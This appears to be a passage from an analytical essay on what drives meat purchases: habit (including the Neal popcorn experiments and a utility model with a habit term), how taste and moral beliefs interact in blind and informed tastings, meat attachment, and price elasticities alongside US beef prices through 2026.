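Neal and colleagues report that people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box in the cinema whether the popcorn was fresh or stale, while people with equally strong habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh in the meeting room. Frequent popcorn eaters being less fussy can't easily explain the cinema result, because they would have been less fussy in the meeting room too. Eating with the non-dominant hand also seemed to make people with strong habits eat less of the stale popcorn.

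The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The 10-point drop for people with strong habits was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though there were so few participants that the data are also compatible with a drop of more than 20 points. The interaction between freshness, habit and setting (or hand) was barely statistically significant in each experiment, and it was not significant in either after adjusting for how much people liked their popcorn.

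Neal and colleagues also found that people who liked their popcorn more ate more of it, with no sign that this was less true of people with strong habits. They take this to mean that the effect of habit didn't depend on liking. But if habit breaks the link between liking and eating, liking should have mattered less to people with strong habits. The test wasn't very sensitive, though, because it pooled people in the cinema with people in the meeting room, where the researchers expected habit to have no effect.

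The popcorn experiment is still the clearest test of whether a food habit follows current liking, because the researchers changed the food and the setting themselves. It suggests that habit can keep people eating when they like a food modestly less, by about one point on a seven-point scale. It provides little evidence about whether habit starts a purchase, because the researchers gave everyone a box of popcorn and excluded people who declined it or ate none. Four years earlier, Wood and Neal had noted that nobody had shown that a cue alone could make someone buy popcorn, as opposed to changing how much they ate once they had started. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people finish the meat on their plates than about whether they buy it out of habit.

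### What people say about their habits

Before the main experiments, Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema. Seventeen said it tasted good or gave a very similar reason. But taste doesn't explain why someone eats 63% of a box of popcorn she dislikes.

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found a similar mismatch in two studies, an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 US college students. In both, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did. But participants emphasised inner states when explaining their behaviour, even when paid to be accurate. They made the same error when explaining other people's behaviour, so the wish to look good can't fully explain it. USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit* gives Mazar's example of someone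 who drinks coffee on the way to work every morning, however tired or alert she is.

Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that a familiar setting brings the usual act to mind, and that the person mistakes that thought for her own choice. The thought "I'll get chicken" feels the same to a shopper whether the shelf prompted it or she weighed up what to cook.

This is a reason to be careful with the reasons people give for buying meat. Some of the buyers who put taste first in the Kansas State survey may have been buying out of habit and using taste to explain it. Taste may still have started the habit, since a shopper who hated chicken is unlikely to have bought it often enough to form one.

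If people prefer explanations that refer to inner states, they should overstate moral reasons as well as taste. A woman who has cooked lentils for twenty years may say that she does it for the animals when she now does it mostly out of habit. The error could therefore inflate every reason in a ranking without changing the order much. Mazar and Wood studied helping and coffee, so the size of the error for meat is unknown.

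People are partly aware of their habits. In diary research that Wood and Neal describe, participants thought their habitual acts revealed less about them than their other acts did. A questionnaire may therefore get better answers by asking people how automatically they buy meat than by asking why they buy it.

### Habit as part of preference

Economists have a different way of representing habit. They assume that what a household ate last week changes how much it wants this week, and they build this into the household's utility. A simple version is:

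U = a·ln(q − g·q_last) + (1 − a)·ln(z)

Here q is the number of portions of meat the household eats this week, q_last is the number it ate last week, z is what it spends on other food, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a is the weight on meat, and the constant g measures habit. If g is 0.5 and the household ate 20 portions last week, the first 10 portions this week only keep it from feeling deprived, and the portions after that add enjoyment.

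Given a food budget m and a price p per portion, the household does best by choosing

q = a·m/p + (1 − a)·g·q_last

Suppose that a is 0.2, g is 0.5, the budget is £60 a week and a portion costs £1. Then q is 12 plus 0.4 times last week's amount, and it settles at 20 portions. If the price doubles to £2, the first term falls to 6. The household eats 6 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 portions, in the first week, which is a fall of 30%. It eats 11.6 the next week and eventually settles at 10, a fall of 50%. In this model, habit delays part of the response to price but doesn't prevent it.

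The household in this model takes account of its past eating but not its future eating. In other versions, it also knows that eating more this week will make it want more later, so it eats less now.

Economists can look for habit in sales records by checking whether past purchases help to predict current ones after allowing for prices and incomes, and whether responses to a price change grow over time. The first check has the same problem as the questionnaires, because a household that loves meat would pass it even if g were zero. A slow response is better evidence of habit, but a household might also take a few weeks to notice the new price or learn another recipe.

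The formula treats habit as part of a household's preferences, so eating 14 portions after the price rise is the best the household can do by its own standards, given what it is used to. In Wood and Neal's account, habit is separate from the shopper's preferences and may work against them. The shelf prompts her to pick up the chicken, though she might have been just as content with something else.

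These accounts can fit the same receipts but make different predictions when something other than the price changes. If a supermarket moves its chicken to another aisle, shoppers' past purchases stay the same, so the simple economic model predicts no change apart from the effect of the extra walk. Wood and Neal would expect some shoppers to forget the chicken, or to stop and think. The popcorn experiment supports them on this point, since moving to a meeting room did not change people's history of eating popcorn. An economist could fit the result by giving the household a separate g for each setting, but the formula would then do little more than restate that people do in each place what they have done there before.

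The accounts also differ on what a person loses when a habit ends. In the economic model, a household that suddenly has to halve its meat feels deprived until it adjusts. In the psychological model, a shopper who stops buying chicken because the store changed its layout might not miss it, particularly if the link between the shelf and the purchase gave no pleasure of its own. A later section takes up the problem of how a preference learner can tell a habit from a preference using only a record of choices.

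### When the setting changes

If the setting triggers the act, changing people's surroundings should do more than changing their minds. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, a later review in the same tradition, draws that conclusion and recommends disrupting the cues, among other methods. Wood and Neal report some supporting evidence from students who moved to a new university. Everyday habits such as reading the newspaper broke down when the move changed the setting in which the students did them, and the students' goals could not explain this.

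Whittle, Nash and colleagues (2024), in *The inclusion of habits in the stage model of self-regulated behavior change*, looked for something similar with red meat in the UK. They surveyed 355 people who ate it, 127 of whom reported at least one of 14 life events in the past two months, including moving house, having a child, retiring and changing jobs. They also asked how automatically people bought products containing red meat at the supermarket, how strongly they intended to cut down, and how far along they were. Of the 355, 260 had not yet decided to cut down or thought it impossible, 52 wanted to but hadn't started, and 43 said they were already doing it.

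People with a recent life event had slightly stronger intentions to cut down on meat, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. But their odds of being further along in doing so were about half those of other people with equally strong intentions. Whittle and colleagues suggest that life events are stressful and that stressed people avoid mental effort. A new parent might decide to feed the family less red meat and then have no time to learn new recipes.

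Habit made no difference to how strongly people intended to cut down on meat. But among those who wanted to cut down, each extra point on the seven-point scale of automatic buying was associated with roughly 44% lower odds of doing so. This fits the idea that habit keeps people from acting on a decision to cut down, though whether they had cut down was self-reported.

The survey does not show that life events weaken meat habits. If they did, automatic buying should have been less of an obstacle for people who had just been through one. Whittle and colleagues looked for that difference only in people's intentions, which habit did not affect anyway, and found none. They didn't test whether habit was less of an obstacle to acting on those intentions after a life event, which is where a weaker habit should have made a difference.

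The study might have missed an effect for other reasons. Someone who retires or gets a new job may keep shopping at the same supermarket, so the cue that matters hasn't changed. Two months is also close to the median time that Lally's volunteers took to form a habit, so some people could already have settled into a new routine. And because the survey took place at a single point in time, it couldn't follow anyone from before an event to after it. The studies of particular events that Whittle and colleagues cite give mixed results. Some found that women ate more meat during pregnancy and others that they ate less, and people who retired either ate less or showed no clear change.

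### What is habitual about eating meat

The popcorn and fruit studies each concerned one act in one setting, whereas eating meat involves many acts. A person might buy the same mince every Thursday, order the same burger at lunch and cook a chicken on Sundays, and only some of these may be habits. She might also buy the mince automatically and then think hard about what to make with it. Lally and colleagues raise the possibility that people perform complicated tasks automatically while still aiming at a goal, and this may apply to cooking dinner, which is much more complicated than eating an apple.

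Habit may also matter less where meat is scarce. Huang, Antonides and Nie (2020), in *Social-Psychological Factors in Food Consumption of Rural Residents*, surveyed people in poor counties of southwest China, each about one food. For eggs, dairy, fish and fruit, but not for meat, habit and a feeling of needing the food predicted people's intention to eat it better than attitudes or social norms did. Habit had no significant direct effect on how much people ate of any of the five foods. Only 86 people answered about meat, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect. But a household that can't afford meat every week has fewer chances to buy it repeatedly and form a habit.

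The same mechanism applies to other foods. A shopper who buys meat-free pieces from the same shelf every Thursday should develop a habit of buying them. Habit can explain why a chicken buyer keeps buying chicken, but explaining why she first chose it requires looking at her reasons for the early purchases. Taste is the reason people mention most.

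## What taste contributes, and what shapes it

A shopper who says she buys chicken for its taste could mean its flavour, which she senses in her mouth. She could also mean that she likes eating it, which depends on texture, smell, appearance and the rest of the meal as well as flavour. Or she could mean that she expects to like it. Only the expectation can influence her in the shop, because she can't try the chicken before she pays for it.

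Surveys usually call all of this "taste". The research organisation Rethink Priorities notes in *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* that several well-known surveys in which taste came first left respondents to decide what the word meant. Some may have meant flavour, and others texture or their general preferences. Answers about unfamiliar food are mostly expectations. Few of the UK adults who called veganism unenjoyable in The Conversation's survey can have lived on a vegan diet.

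The distinction between flavour and expected enjoyment matters because different things change each one. A manufacturer can change a product's flavour by changing the recipe, while a news report about a farm can change how much people expect to enjoy its chicken without altering the chicken.

### How people learn to like meat

Allen, Gupta and Monnier (2008), in *The Interactive Effect of Cultural Symbols and Human Values on Taste Evaluation*, review evidence from newborns' facial expressions that babies like sweet things and recoil from bitter and sour ones. Experience then changes these preferences a great deal. Someone's first beer probably tastes unpleasantly bitter, but people tend to drink beer in pubs and at parties, and the pleasure of the company makes the beer more appealing. Experience can also put people off a food, for example if it makes them sick.

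Allen and colleagues don't trace this process for meat, but it could easily apply there. A child who eats roast chicken with gravy and crisp potatoes with her family on Sundays might come to like the chicken partly because of the company and the other food. Cuisine adds to the effect. Where most traditional meals contain meat, cooks have had a lot of practice with it, and a person who puts meat-free pieces into her grandmother's chicken recipe is trying them in a dish designed for chicken.

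If so, moral beliefs can indirectly affect how much a person likes meat. A child whose parents avoid meat on principle never gets those Sunday dinners. She may grow up disliking the smell of roast chicken without having made a moral judgment about eating meat herself.

### Blind and informed tastings

To separate flavour from expectation, researchers compare blind tastings, in which people don't know what they are eating, with informed tastings, in which they do. Some also ask people how much they expect to like a product before they taste it. Grasso, Rondoni and colleagues used all three conditions with 99 UK consumers, who rated a beef burger, a plant-based burger and a hybrid of 60% beef and 40% vegetables.

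People tend to bring their judgment of a food into line with what they already believe about it, which psychologists call assimilation. A simple formula expresses the idea:

informed liking = (1 − w) × blind liking + w × expected liking

The weight w runs from 0, where expectation has no effect on the informed score, to 1, where expectation alone determines it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a blind tasting score both chicken and meat-free pieces at 60 out of 100, but expect 70 from the chicken and 40 from the meat-free pieces. If w is 0.3, the informed scores are 63 for the chicken and 54 for the meat-free pieces. If the manufacturer then improves the recipe so that the meat-free pieces score 70 blind, their informed score rises only to 61, still below the chicken's, at least until people revise their expectations.

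Assimilation alone does not explain some cases. *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat* (Anderson and Barrett, 2016) cites an experiment in which people enjoyed salmon-flavoured ice cream if they believed it was a savoury frozen mousse, but disliked it if they expected sweet ice cream. People usually expect to like ice cream, so assimilation to that expectation would have raised their ratings.

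Sogari, Caputo and colleagues (2023), in *A sensory study on consumer valuation for plant-based meat alternatives*, recruited 175 people who regularly ate meat burgers, more than half of them students, for a tasting at Cornell University in September 2019. Each tried four patties without a bun: beef, a hybrid of about three quarters beef and one quarter mushroom, a pea-protein burger (the Beyond Burger) and a soy burger (the Impossible Burger), which contains a protein that closely mimics the taste of meat. Eighty-five people tasted blind, and the other 90 were told what each burger was, with the Impossible Burger described as "animal-like protein".

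Blind and informed tasters both ranked the Impossible Burger first and beef second. The labels changed the order lower down, where blind tasters preferred the pea-protein burger to the hybrid and informed tasters preferred the hybrid. Blind tasters correctly identified the beef burger but still preferred the Impossible Burger, so a plant-based product can taste recognisably different from meat and still be the favourite. The researchers added only a pinch of salt to each sample, which may have put the beef at a disadvantage because manufacturers usually season plant-based patties.

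Many people don't seem to insist on an exact copy of meat either. Rethink Priorities describes a survey in which 1,039 Germans rated how meat alternatives should taste, from identical to meat (0) to nothing like it (100). The average answer was 46, and opinions varied widely. In a study of 93 Dutch meat eaters, how much people liked a dish had little to do with how closely the substitute in it resembled meat.

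Caputo, Sogari and Van Loo (2022), in *Do plant-based and blend meat alternatives taste like meat?*, used the same four types of burger at the same Cornell centre in the same month as the other study, so the two probably share many participants. There were 172 participants, 86 in each condition. After the tasting, they chose repeatedly among the burgers at varying prices, or could buy none. Beef came first in both conditions, even though tasters in the other study had ranked the Impossible Burger above it.

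Participants in this study's "blind" group saw the burgers' names and descriptions when they chose, but didn't know which of the four they had just eaten was which. They had to rely on what they expected of each burger, while the informed group could match each name to a burger they had tasted. According to Rethink Priorities, the informed group was willing to pay $0.91 more than the blind group for the Impossible Burger and $0.77 less for the beef. These differences were not statistically significant, but they would make sense if people had expected too little of the Impossible Burger.

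Two smaller studies that Rethink Priorities summarises compared blind and informed ratings from the same people. Martin and colleagues asked 102 French consumers to compare a pork sausage with a plant-based one on a scale from −10 (strong preference for pork) to 10 (strong preference for the plant-based sausage). The average was −6.2 in the blind tasting and −4.3 once people had seen the packaging. Participants also read about the health and environmental benefits of eating more plant protein, so their preference may have shifted without any change in how the sausages tasted to them. Schouteten and colleagues studied 53 people and found that liking rose by only 0.2 on a nine-point scale when people knew what they were eating, from 4.7 for a plant-based burger and from 6.5 for a meat burger. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

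The labels in these tastings had fairly small effects, in different directions. This isn't surprising, since a label can only bring to mind what people already believe about a product, and they may believe that pea protein is bland or that it is good for them. The products have also changed. Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto (2026), in *Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats*, credit advances in protein structure and flavour chemistry with improving plant-based products, so a burger's rank in 2019 is a poor guide to how its successors would do now.

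### When beliefs change the flavour

Anderson and Barrett tested whether moral information could change how meat tastes. In their first study, 117 students each tried two identical samples of organic beef jerky. One came with a description of a farm where cattle grazed outdoors, and the other with a description of a factory farm that kept them in indoor pens. Students thought the "factory-farmed" jerky looked, smelled and tasted worse. They would have paid 22% less for it and ate 8% less of it.

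These students saw both descriptions, so they could have guessed what the study was about and adjusted their ratings. Anderson and Barrett argue that people would be unlikely to fake how much they ate. But a student who disapproves of factory farming might stop eating sooner even if the jerky tastes just as good to her. The samples weighed only two grams, so the 8% difference was less than a fifth of a gram.

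The second study partly avoids this problem because each person read only one description. The researchers offered roast beef to passers-by on a Boston campus and analysed the ratings of 248 people. Those who read about a factory farm liked the beef less than those who read about a humane farm or read a neutral description of where the meat was sold. The humane description made no difference compared with the neutral one, and adding that factory farming keeps meat affordable did not significantly improve ratings of the factory-farmed beef. The description accounted for only about 4% of the variance in liking. The analysis left out two people who refused the beef after reading about the factory farm, which would make the effect look slightly smaller than it was.

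In the third study, 114 students tried the same ham three times, first with no description and then with each of the two farm descriptions. They found the "humane" ham less salty and less greasy than the other two, and the "factory-farmed" ham less fresh. The descriptions had no significant effect on how sweet, bitter or sour the ham seemed. Anderson and Barrett say that factory-farmed meat tasted saltier, but this was true only in comparison with the humane sample. Because the unlabelled ham always came first, comparisons with it may also reflect the order of tasting.

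The students in this study would have paid $5.85 for a pound of the unlabelled ham, $4.61 for the factory-farmed ham and $6.63 for the humane ham, though they found the humane ham no more pleasant than the unlabelled ham. So a description of how animals lived can affect what people are willing to pay for meat without making it taste better.

Anderson and Barrett offer several explanations for why the humane description did not improve the taste. Bad news may affect people more than good news, or any mention of the animal may spoil the meal a little and cancel out the benefit. People may also picture contented cows in green fields unless told otherwise. If so, their enjoyment of unlabelled meat already depends on a possibly false belief about animals. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

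They also don't show that moral concern causes the effect. Anderson and Barrett did not measure how much participants cared about animals, and someone with no interest in animal welfare might still expect factory-farmed meat to be dirty or low-quality. Researchers could test whether moral concern is responsible by measuring participants' moral attitudes beforehand and checking whether the description had a larger effect on those who cared more.

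Allen and colleagues measured people's values beforehand, but not their views about animals. Their 160 participants, students and staff at an Australian university, tasted either a beef sausage roll or a vegetarian one. The researchers told them at random that it was beef or vegetarian, regardless of which they ate. The two rolls tasted similar, and in an earlier pilot 69% of tasters had believed the vegetarian one was meat. Participants had first rated how important various values were in their lives, including "social power", which covers authority, wealth, public image and the like.

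Whether people actually ate the beef or the vegetarian roll made no detectable difference to their ratings, but which one they believed they were eating did, depending on their values. Those who cared little about social power rated the roll higher when they thought it was vegetarian, while those who cared a lot about it tended to rate it higher when they thought it was beef, though this difference was not significant. Allen and colleagues argue that meat symbolises power and that food tastes better to people when it stands for values they share. In a pilot survey, however, people associated wanting power only slightly more with liking the beef roll (3.7 on a seven-point scale) than with liking the vegetarian roll (3.2).

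This experiment comes closest to showing that a person's values affect how meat tastes to her, but the value involved is how much she cares about power, not concern for animals. People who don't care about power might also care more about animals or their health, and the analysis can't tell which of these affected the ratings. The effect added about 4 percentage points to the explained variance in ratings of two products that the researchers had chosen because they tasted alike. Beliefs and values probably matter less when flavours differ more, as they did among the Cornell burgers.

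### Liking the taste as a defence

People cite taste both to explain and to defend eating meat. Psychologists have found that people commonly justify eating meat as natural, normal, necessary or nice, where "nice" means that it tastes good. Ruby and Broad (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Conventional, Regenerative, Plant-Based, and Cell-Cultured Meat*, summarise research by Piazza and colleagues showing that people who endorsed these justifications more strongly ate animal products more often and felt less guilty about it.

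This fits the idea that justifications reduce guilt. But it would also fit if people who love meat and have never felt guilty about eating it agree that it is nice simply because they enjoy it. Both could be true. A man whose vegetarian sister asks how he can eat lamb may truthfully answer that it is delicious, and the answer may also spare him from thinking about the lamb.

Graça, Calheiros and Oliveira (2015), in *Attached to meat?*, developed a questionnaire that measures pleasure alongside other ties to meat. The Meat Attachment Questionnaire has 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They fall into four groups:

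- **Pleasure**, which the researchers call hedonism: for example, being a big fan of meat.
- **Affinity**, or the absence of bad feelings about eating meat. A person scores high by disagreeing that meat reminds her of animals' suffering or of disease.
- **Entitlement**: for example, the belief that everyone has an unquestionable right to eat meat.
- **Dependence**: for example, expecting to feel weak or sad without meat.

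Entitlement, the belief that one has a right to eat meat, counts here as a moral attitude, and some of the affinity statements come close to being one. In an online survey of 1,023 people in Portugal, pleasure in eating meat correlated with entitlement at 0.57 and with the belief that humans are superior to animals at 0.31. People who enjoy meat may have persuaded themselves that they have a right to eat it, or they may enjoy it more because they have no qualms. Some of the correlation could also come from people who tend to agree with any statement.

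The other scales predicted willingness to eat less meat better than pleasure did. After allowing for people's attitudes to meat and how often they ate it, pleasure explained another 3% of the variance in willingness to cut down, entitlement 6% and dependence 12%. Graça and colleagues found much the same in a second survey, of 318 Americans. These results don't show that enjoyment matters little, because the attitude questions already included a rating of meat from "unpleasant" to "pleasant".

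Ruby and Broad gave the questionnaire to 581 people in the US and UK and found that those more attached to meat had more favourable attitudes to conventional meat and less favourable ones to plant-based meat. They had also predicted that more attached people would have a better opinion of cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter. That would be reasonable if attachment were mainly a liking for the flavour of meat, but they found no significant link. This is only weak evidence that attachment involves more than flavour, because most participants had presumably never eaten cultured meat, and the attitude questions covered things like safety and naturalness but not taste. The researchers also recruited equal numbers of omnivores, vegetarians and vegans, so the strength of these links doesn't carry over to the general population.

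Graça and colleagues expected people strongly attached to meat to be especially prone to rationalise eating it, but they presented this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. Researchers could ask one group how much they enjoy meat after reading a criticism of meat eating, and ask another group without showing them the criticism. If the first group reported more enjoyment, at least part of their answer would be defensive. Until someone runs such an experiment, surveys can't show how much of the reported pleasure is defensive.

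### Which part of taste depends on moral belief

In a blind tasting, what a person thinks about the animal doesn't affect the flavour she senses, because she doesn't know which animal, if any, she is eating. Her preferences still depend on what she has eaten before, which her own or her parents' moral beliefs may have influenced. But if a burger tastes bland to her in one blind tasting, changing her beliefs won't make it taste savoury in another the next day.

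Moral beliefs can affect how much people expect to like meat and how much they like it once they know what it is. For most meat eaters, the effect is probably small in everyday shopping, because an ordinary pack of chicken doesn't describe how the bird lived. Even explicit descriptions made only a modest difference in Anderson and Barrett's experiments. The effect may be much larger for someone who has come to find meat disgusting. Graça and colleagues describe disgust and attachment to meat as opposite ends of a scale, and link disgust to people internalizing a moral objection.

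Taste is partly independent of moral attitudes, but studies that compare the two as competing explanations can underestimate the influence of morality. For example, a woman who visits a pig farm, finds that bacon no longer tastes right and stops buying it would probably say in a survey that she gave it up because of the taste.

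## Price and what buyers will pay

Chicken prices vary from shop to shop, so two people with the same tastes and the same views about animals may buy different amounts only because one of them lives near a cheaper supermarket. The price alone therefore reveals nothing about either of them. How they respond to it does reveal something, because paying more for chicken leaves less money for everything else.

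Suppose a shopper usually buys a pack of chicken at £4, but when the price rises to £5 she buys meat-free pieces at £3.50 instead. Her willingness to pay for the chicken, the highest price at which she would still buy it, is between £4 and £5. The chicken is worth between 50p and £1.50 more to her than the meat-free pieces, since she bought it when it was 50p more expensive but not when it was £1.50 more expensive. If the shop then cut the price of the meat-free pieces to £2, she would stop buying chicken at some price between £2.50 and £3.50. She would like chicken as much as before, but her willingness to pay for it would have fallen by £1.50.

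Her purchases also don't show why the chicken is worth more to her. Perhaps she never thinks about the animals and likes chicken £1 better. Or perhaps the flavour and a familiar recipe are worth £3 extra to her, and her discomfort about how the bird lived takes off £2. Either way, she would buy it at £4 but not at £5. So buying chicken shows only that any moral concern she has was too small to change her choice at that price.

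The Business Times' *Skyrocketing beef prices finally have Americans reaching their spending limit* describes Aaron Kaufman, a 32-year-old who tries to eat a lot of protein and used to rely on ground beef. When he moved from Brooklyn, where it cost $6 a pound, to Manhattan, where his local shop charged $8, he switched mostly to chicken. He still prefers the taste of beef and buys it on sale. His limit seems to lie between $6 and $8 a pound, although his rent had also gone up, which may have lowered it.

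Beef prices are still below the most that some shoppers would pay. UPR's *Beef prices are on the rise* (2026) reports that Texas shopper Sheri Moczygemba would rather pay the high price than save money by eating something she doesn't love. Her purchases show that she will pay at least the current price, but not how much more she would pay.

### How much prices change purchases

Shoppers differ in how much they will pay for meat, so when its price rises, some stop buying it and others carry on. Economists measure the total response by the own-price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5%.

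*Meat taxes in Europe can be designed to avoid overburdening low-income consumers* summarises two meta-analyses, by Gallet and by Andreyeva and colleagues, which pool estimates from many studies. The table lists their results alongside the figures that Kansas State University uses to track US demand, taken from Tonsor (2026), *Updated Overview of KSU Domestic Meat Demand Indices*.

| Meat | Gallet | Andreyeva and colleagues | Kansas State University |
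|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | −0.99 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Pork | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.31 |
| Poultry | −0.78 | −0.68 | −0.34 (chicken) |

These estimates imply that a 10% rise in the price of beef would cut purchases by 5% to 10%. Meat purchases usually fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so people spend more on meat in total.

The estimates differ partly because studies define meat differently. Studies of narrow categories tend to find a stronger response to price (−0.66 on average) than studies that treat all meat as one product (−0.5). Someone who finds mince too expensive can easily buy chicken instead, but if all meat becomes expensive she has to change what she cooks. And if habit slows people down, as in the household model earlier, a study of the weeks after a price rise will find a smaller response than a study of the following years.

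*Taxes to red and processed meat to promote sustainable and healthy diets* reports that in Mexico between 2018 and 2022, the price elasticity of demand was −0.79 for red meat and −0.83 for processed meat. Households with higher incomes were less sensitive to the price of both.

People also buy more meat as they get richer. The income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when income rises by 1%. Older US estimates in *Changes in the nutrient content of american diets* put it at 0.43 for meats and 0.30 for poultry. In urban China, *How Does Income Heterogeneity Affect Future Perspectives on Food Consumption?* found elasticities of 0.57 to 1.02 across foods for low-income households, but only 0.16 to 0.24 for high-income ones. Purchases of beef, mutton and seafood rose most with income.

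Willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much people like meat. A poor household that stops buying beef at $8 a pound may like it more than a rich household that keeps buying it, because $8 is a larger sacrifice for the poor household.

### Record beef prices in the United States

Beef prices in the US rose quickly from 2020, which makes them a natural test of how much buyers will pay. Tonsor (2026), in *Beef-Cattle Market Outlook*, gives these annual figures:

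| Year | Average retail price per pound | Pounds of beef per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $6.38 | 58.2 |
| 2021 | $6.95 | 58.9 |
| 2022 | $7.30 | 59.0 |
| 2023 | $7.60 | 57.8 |
| 2024 | $8.01 | 59.1 |
| 2025 | $8.84 | 59.3 |

Prices in general rose by about 25% over this period, so beef became about 11% more expensive after inflation. To see how much beef we should expect people to buy at that price if nothing else had changed, we can use the formula behind the Kansas State demand index:

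expected quantity = starting quantity × (price now / starting price)^e

Here e is the elasticity, and both prices are adjusted for inflation. With e at −0.479, the expected quantity for 2025 is 58.2 × 1.11^(−0.479), or about 55.4 pounds per person. The actual figure was 59.3, about 7% more. Economists call this a rise in demand, meaning that people will buy more than before at any given price.

Government statisticians estimate the pounds in the table from supply, not from records of what people buy. They add production, imports and opening stocks, subtract exports and whatever is left in storage, and divide by the population. Fresh beef doesn't keep, so shops have to sell roughly what arrives, and they lower the price if they can't. As Tonsor points out, a stable quantity alone is weak evidence of how keen buyers are. The evidence of strong demand is that shops sold about the same amount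 per person without having to lower the price.

Coffey and Tonsor (2025), in *A Microeconomic Assessment of the US Retail Beef Market*, used the same elasticity to estimate how much of the price rise came from demand. They projected that US beef consumption would fall from 28.72 billion pounds in 2024 to 28.55 billion in 2025. If demand had stayed the same, this drop in supply would have raised the price by about 10 cents a pound. The actual rise was 79 cents, so they attributed 87% of it to higher demand.

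This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact elasticity. If buyers were only half as sensitive to price as Coffey and Tonsor assumed, the drop in supply would explain about 25% of the rise. It would explain all of the rise only if the elasticity were about −0.06, far closer to zero than any estimate in the table.

They also didn't adjust for inflation, which probably accounts for more than 20 of the 79 cents. And they treated all beef as one product, though its quality has improved. According to Tonsor, the share of US beef in the two highest quality grades rose from 65% around 2010 to 84% in 2025, so some of the extra money buys better meat. Demand in this sense also rises when incomes rise or other foods become more expensive, so higher demand doesn't necessarily mean that Americans have come to like beef more.

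Other economists give more weight to supply. In *Ground beef topped $7 a pound this year* (John, 2026), Sylvain Charlebois of Dalhousie University ranks the shrinking cattle herd as the main cause of high prices "by a wide margin", while David Anderson of Texas A&M University thinks growing demand is probably more important. The government counted 28.45 million beef cows in July 2026, the fewest on record for that month. The two may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Heavier cattle and more imports have made up for most of the missing cows, so supply has changed little from one year to the next. But there would presumably have been much more beef, at lower prices, if the herd hadn't shrunk.

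### Signs of a limit in 2026

The average price of ground beef rose from $5.55 a pound in January 2025 to $6.75 a year later, according to Agri-Pulse's *High prices fail to deter beef buyers*, and reached $7.12 in July 2026. In the 13 weeks to mid-July, beef sales by volume fell 0.3% from a year earlier, after growing about 5% in the same weeks of each of the two previous years. The Business Times took this as a sign that Americans had finally reached the limit of what they would pay.

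But a 0.3% fall is small for such a large price rise. Ground beef cost 9.4% more in July than a year before, or roughly 5.5% more after inflation. If prices of other cuts rose by a similar amount, an elasticity of −0.479 implies that purchases should have fallen by 2% to 3%. Demand was probably still growing, but too slowly to offset the higher price. In November, the US Department of Agriculture forecast about 59 pounds of beef per person for 2026, almost the same as in 2025. Abasto's *Cautious Shoppers Squeeze Grocery Sales Volume* reported that by early October the average price of beef items was 0.5% lower than a year earlier, so the pressure on buyers may have eased.

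Many shoppers also don't seem to cut back gradually as prices rise. Dave Weaber, an analyst at the research company Terrain, says in Western Livestock Journal's *High prices haven’t slowed beef buyers* (2026) that buyers of ground beef are very consistent, and that someone who buys one pound a week goes on buying one pound. That could mean they like beef a great deal, or that they pick up the usual pack out of habit without looking at the price. Tonsor argues in Fox LA's *Beef prices are close to record highs* that nothing forces shoppers to pay more for beef and that they choose to. He is right that nothing forces them, but a shopper who doesn't notice the new price hasn't decided that beef is worth it.

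### What people say they would pay

Sales figures reflect both supply and demand, but researchers can isolate demand by varying prices in a survey. In Kansas State's monthly survey, each respondent makes nine choices among proteins at prices set by the researchers, some as if in a shop and some as if in a restaurant. The researchers use these choices to estimate the price at which the typical US resident would be indifferent between buying a product and not buying it.

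Tonsor and Bina report that the price people were willing to pay for ground beef in shops rose from $7.26 a pound in 2020 to $9.18 in 2025. That is a 26% rise, compared with general inflation of 24%, so people were willing to pay only about 2% more after inflation. The survey is much weaker evidence of growing demand than the sales figures, though the comparison isn't exact because the sales figures cover all beef. Willingness to pay for bacon, and for beans and rice, also rose faster than inflation, so the increase wasn't specific to beef or even to meat.

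The survey figures are also unstable. Willingness to pay for ground beef was $10.09 in January 2026, $8.40 in February and $10.54 in August. The 17% drop from January to February was too fast to be a change in taste, so much of this movement probably reflects who answered the survey or how carefully they answered. *Beef Demand Strengthens Despite Continued Household Financial Pressure* (St. James, 2026) reports an increase in willingness to pay for beef in September, but this may mean little for the same reason.

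The survey may overstate what people would pay for meat, because nobody in it has to pay for what they choose. If the typical person really would pay $10.54 for a pound of ground beef, a price of about $7 should put off few people, but The Business Times reports that roughly 40% of beef buyers said they were buying it less often. It's also possible that people would pay $10.54 for an occasional pound but not for one every week.

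People's accounts of their own shopping don't match sales very well either. If 40% of buyers had cut back substantially, sales would probably have fallen by much more than 0.3%, unless others had bought much more. There is some evidence that they did, as a group of younger shoppers who want a lot of protein kept paying the higher prices. But some of the 40% may have cut back only a little, or meant to cut back and didn't.

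### Cheaper plant-based meat

When beef prices rise, people may switch to another meat rather than eat less meat overall. Kaufman switched to chicken, and chicken consumption kept rising in 2026 as beef sales weakened. For someone who cares about animals, this could be worse, because it takes many chickens to replace the meat from one cow.

Plant-based meat might attract some of these shoppers if it were cheaper. Economists measure this effect with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. The elasticity is positive if cheaper plant-based meat leads people to buy less beef, which makes the two products substitutes, and negative if people buy more of both, which makes them complements. Zhao and colleagues in 2022 and Tonsor and Bina in 2023 published conflicting estimates for plant-based meat, but both were very small.

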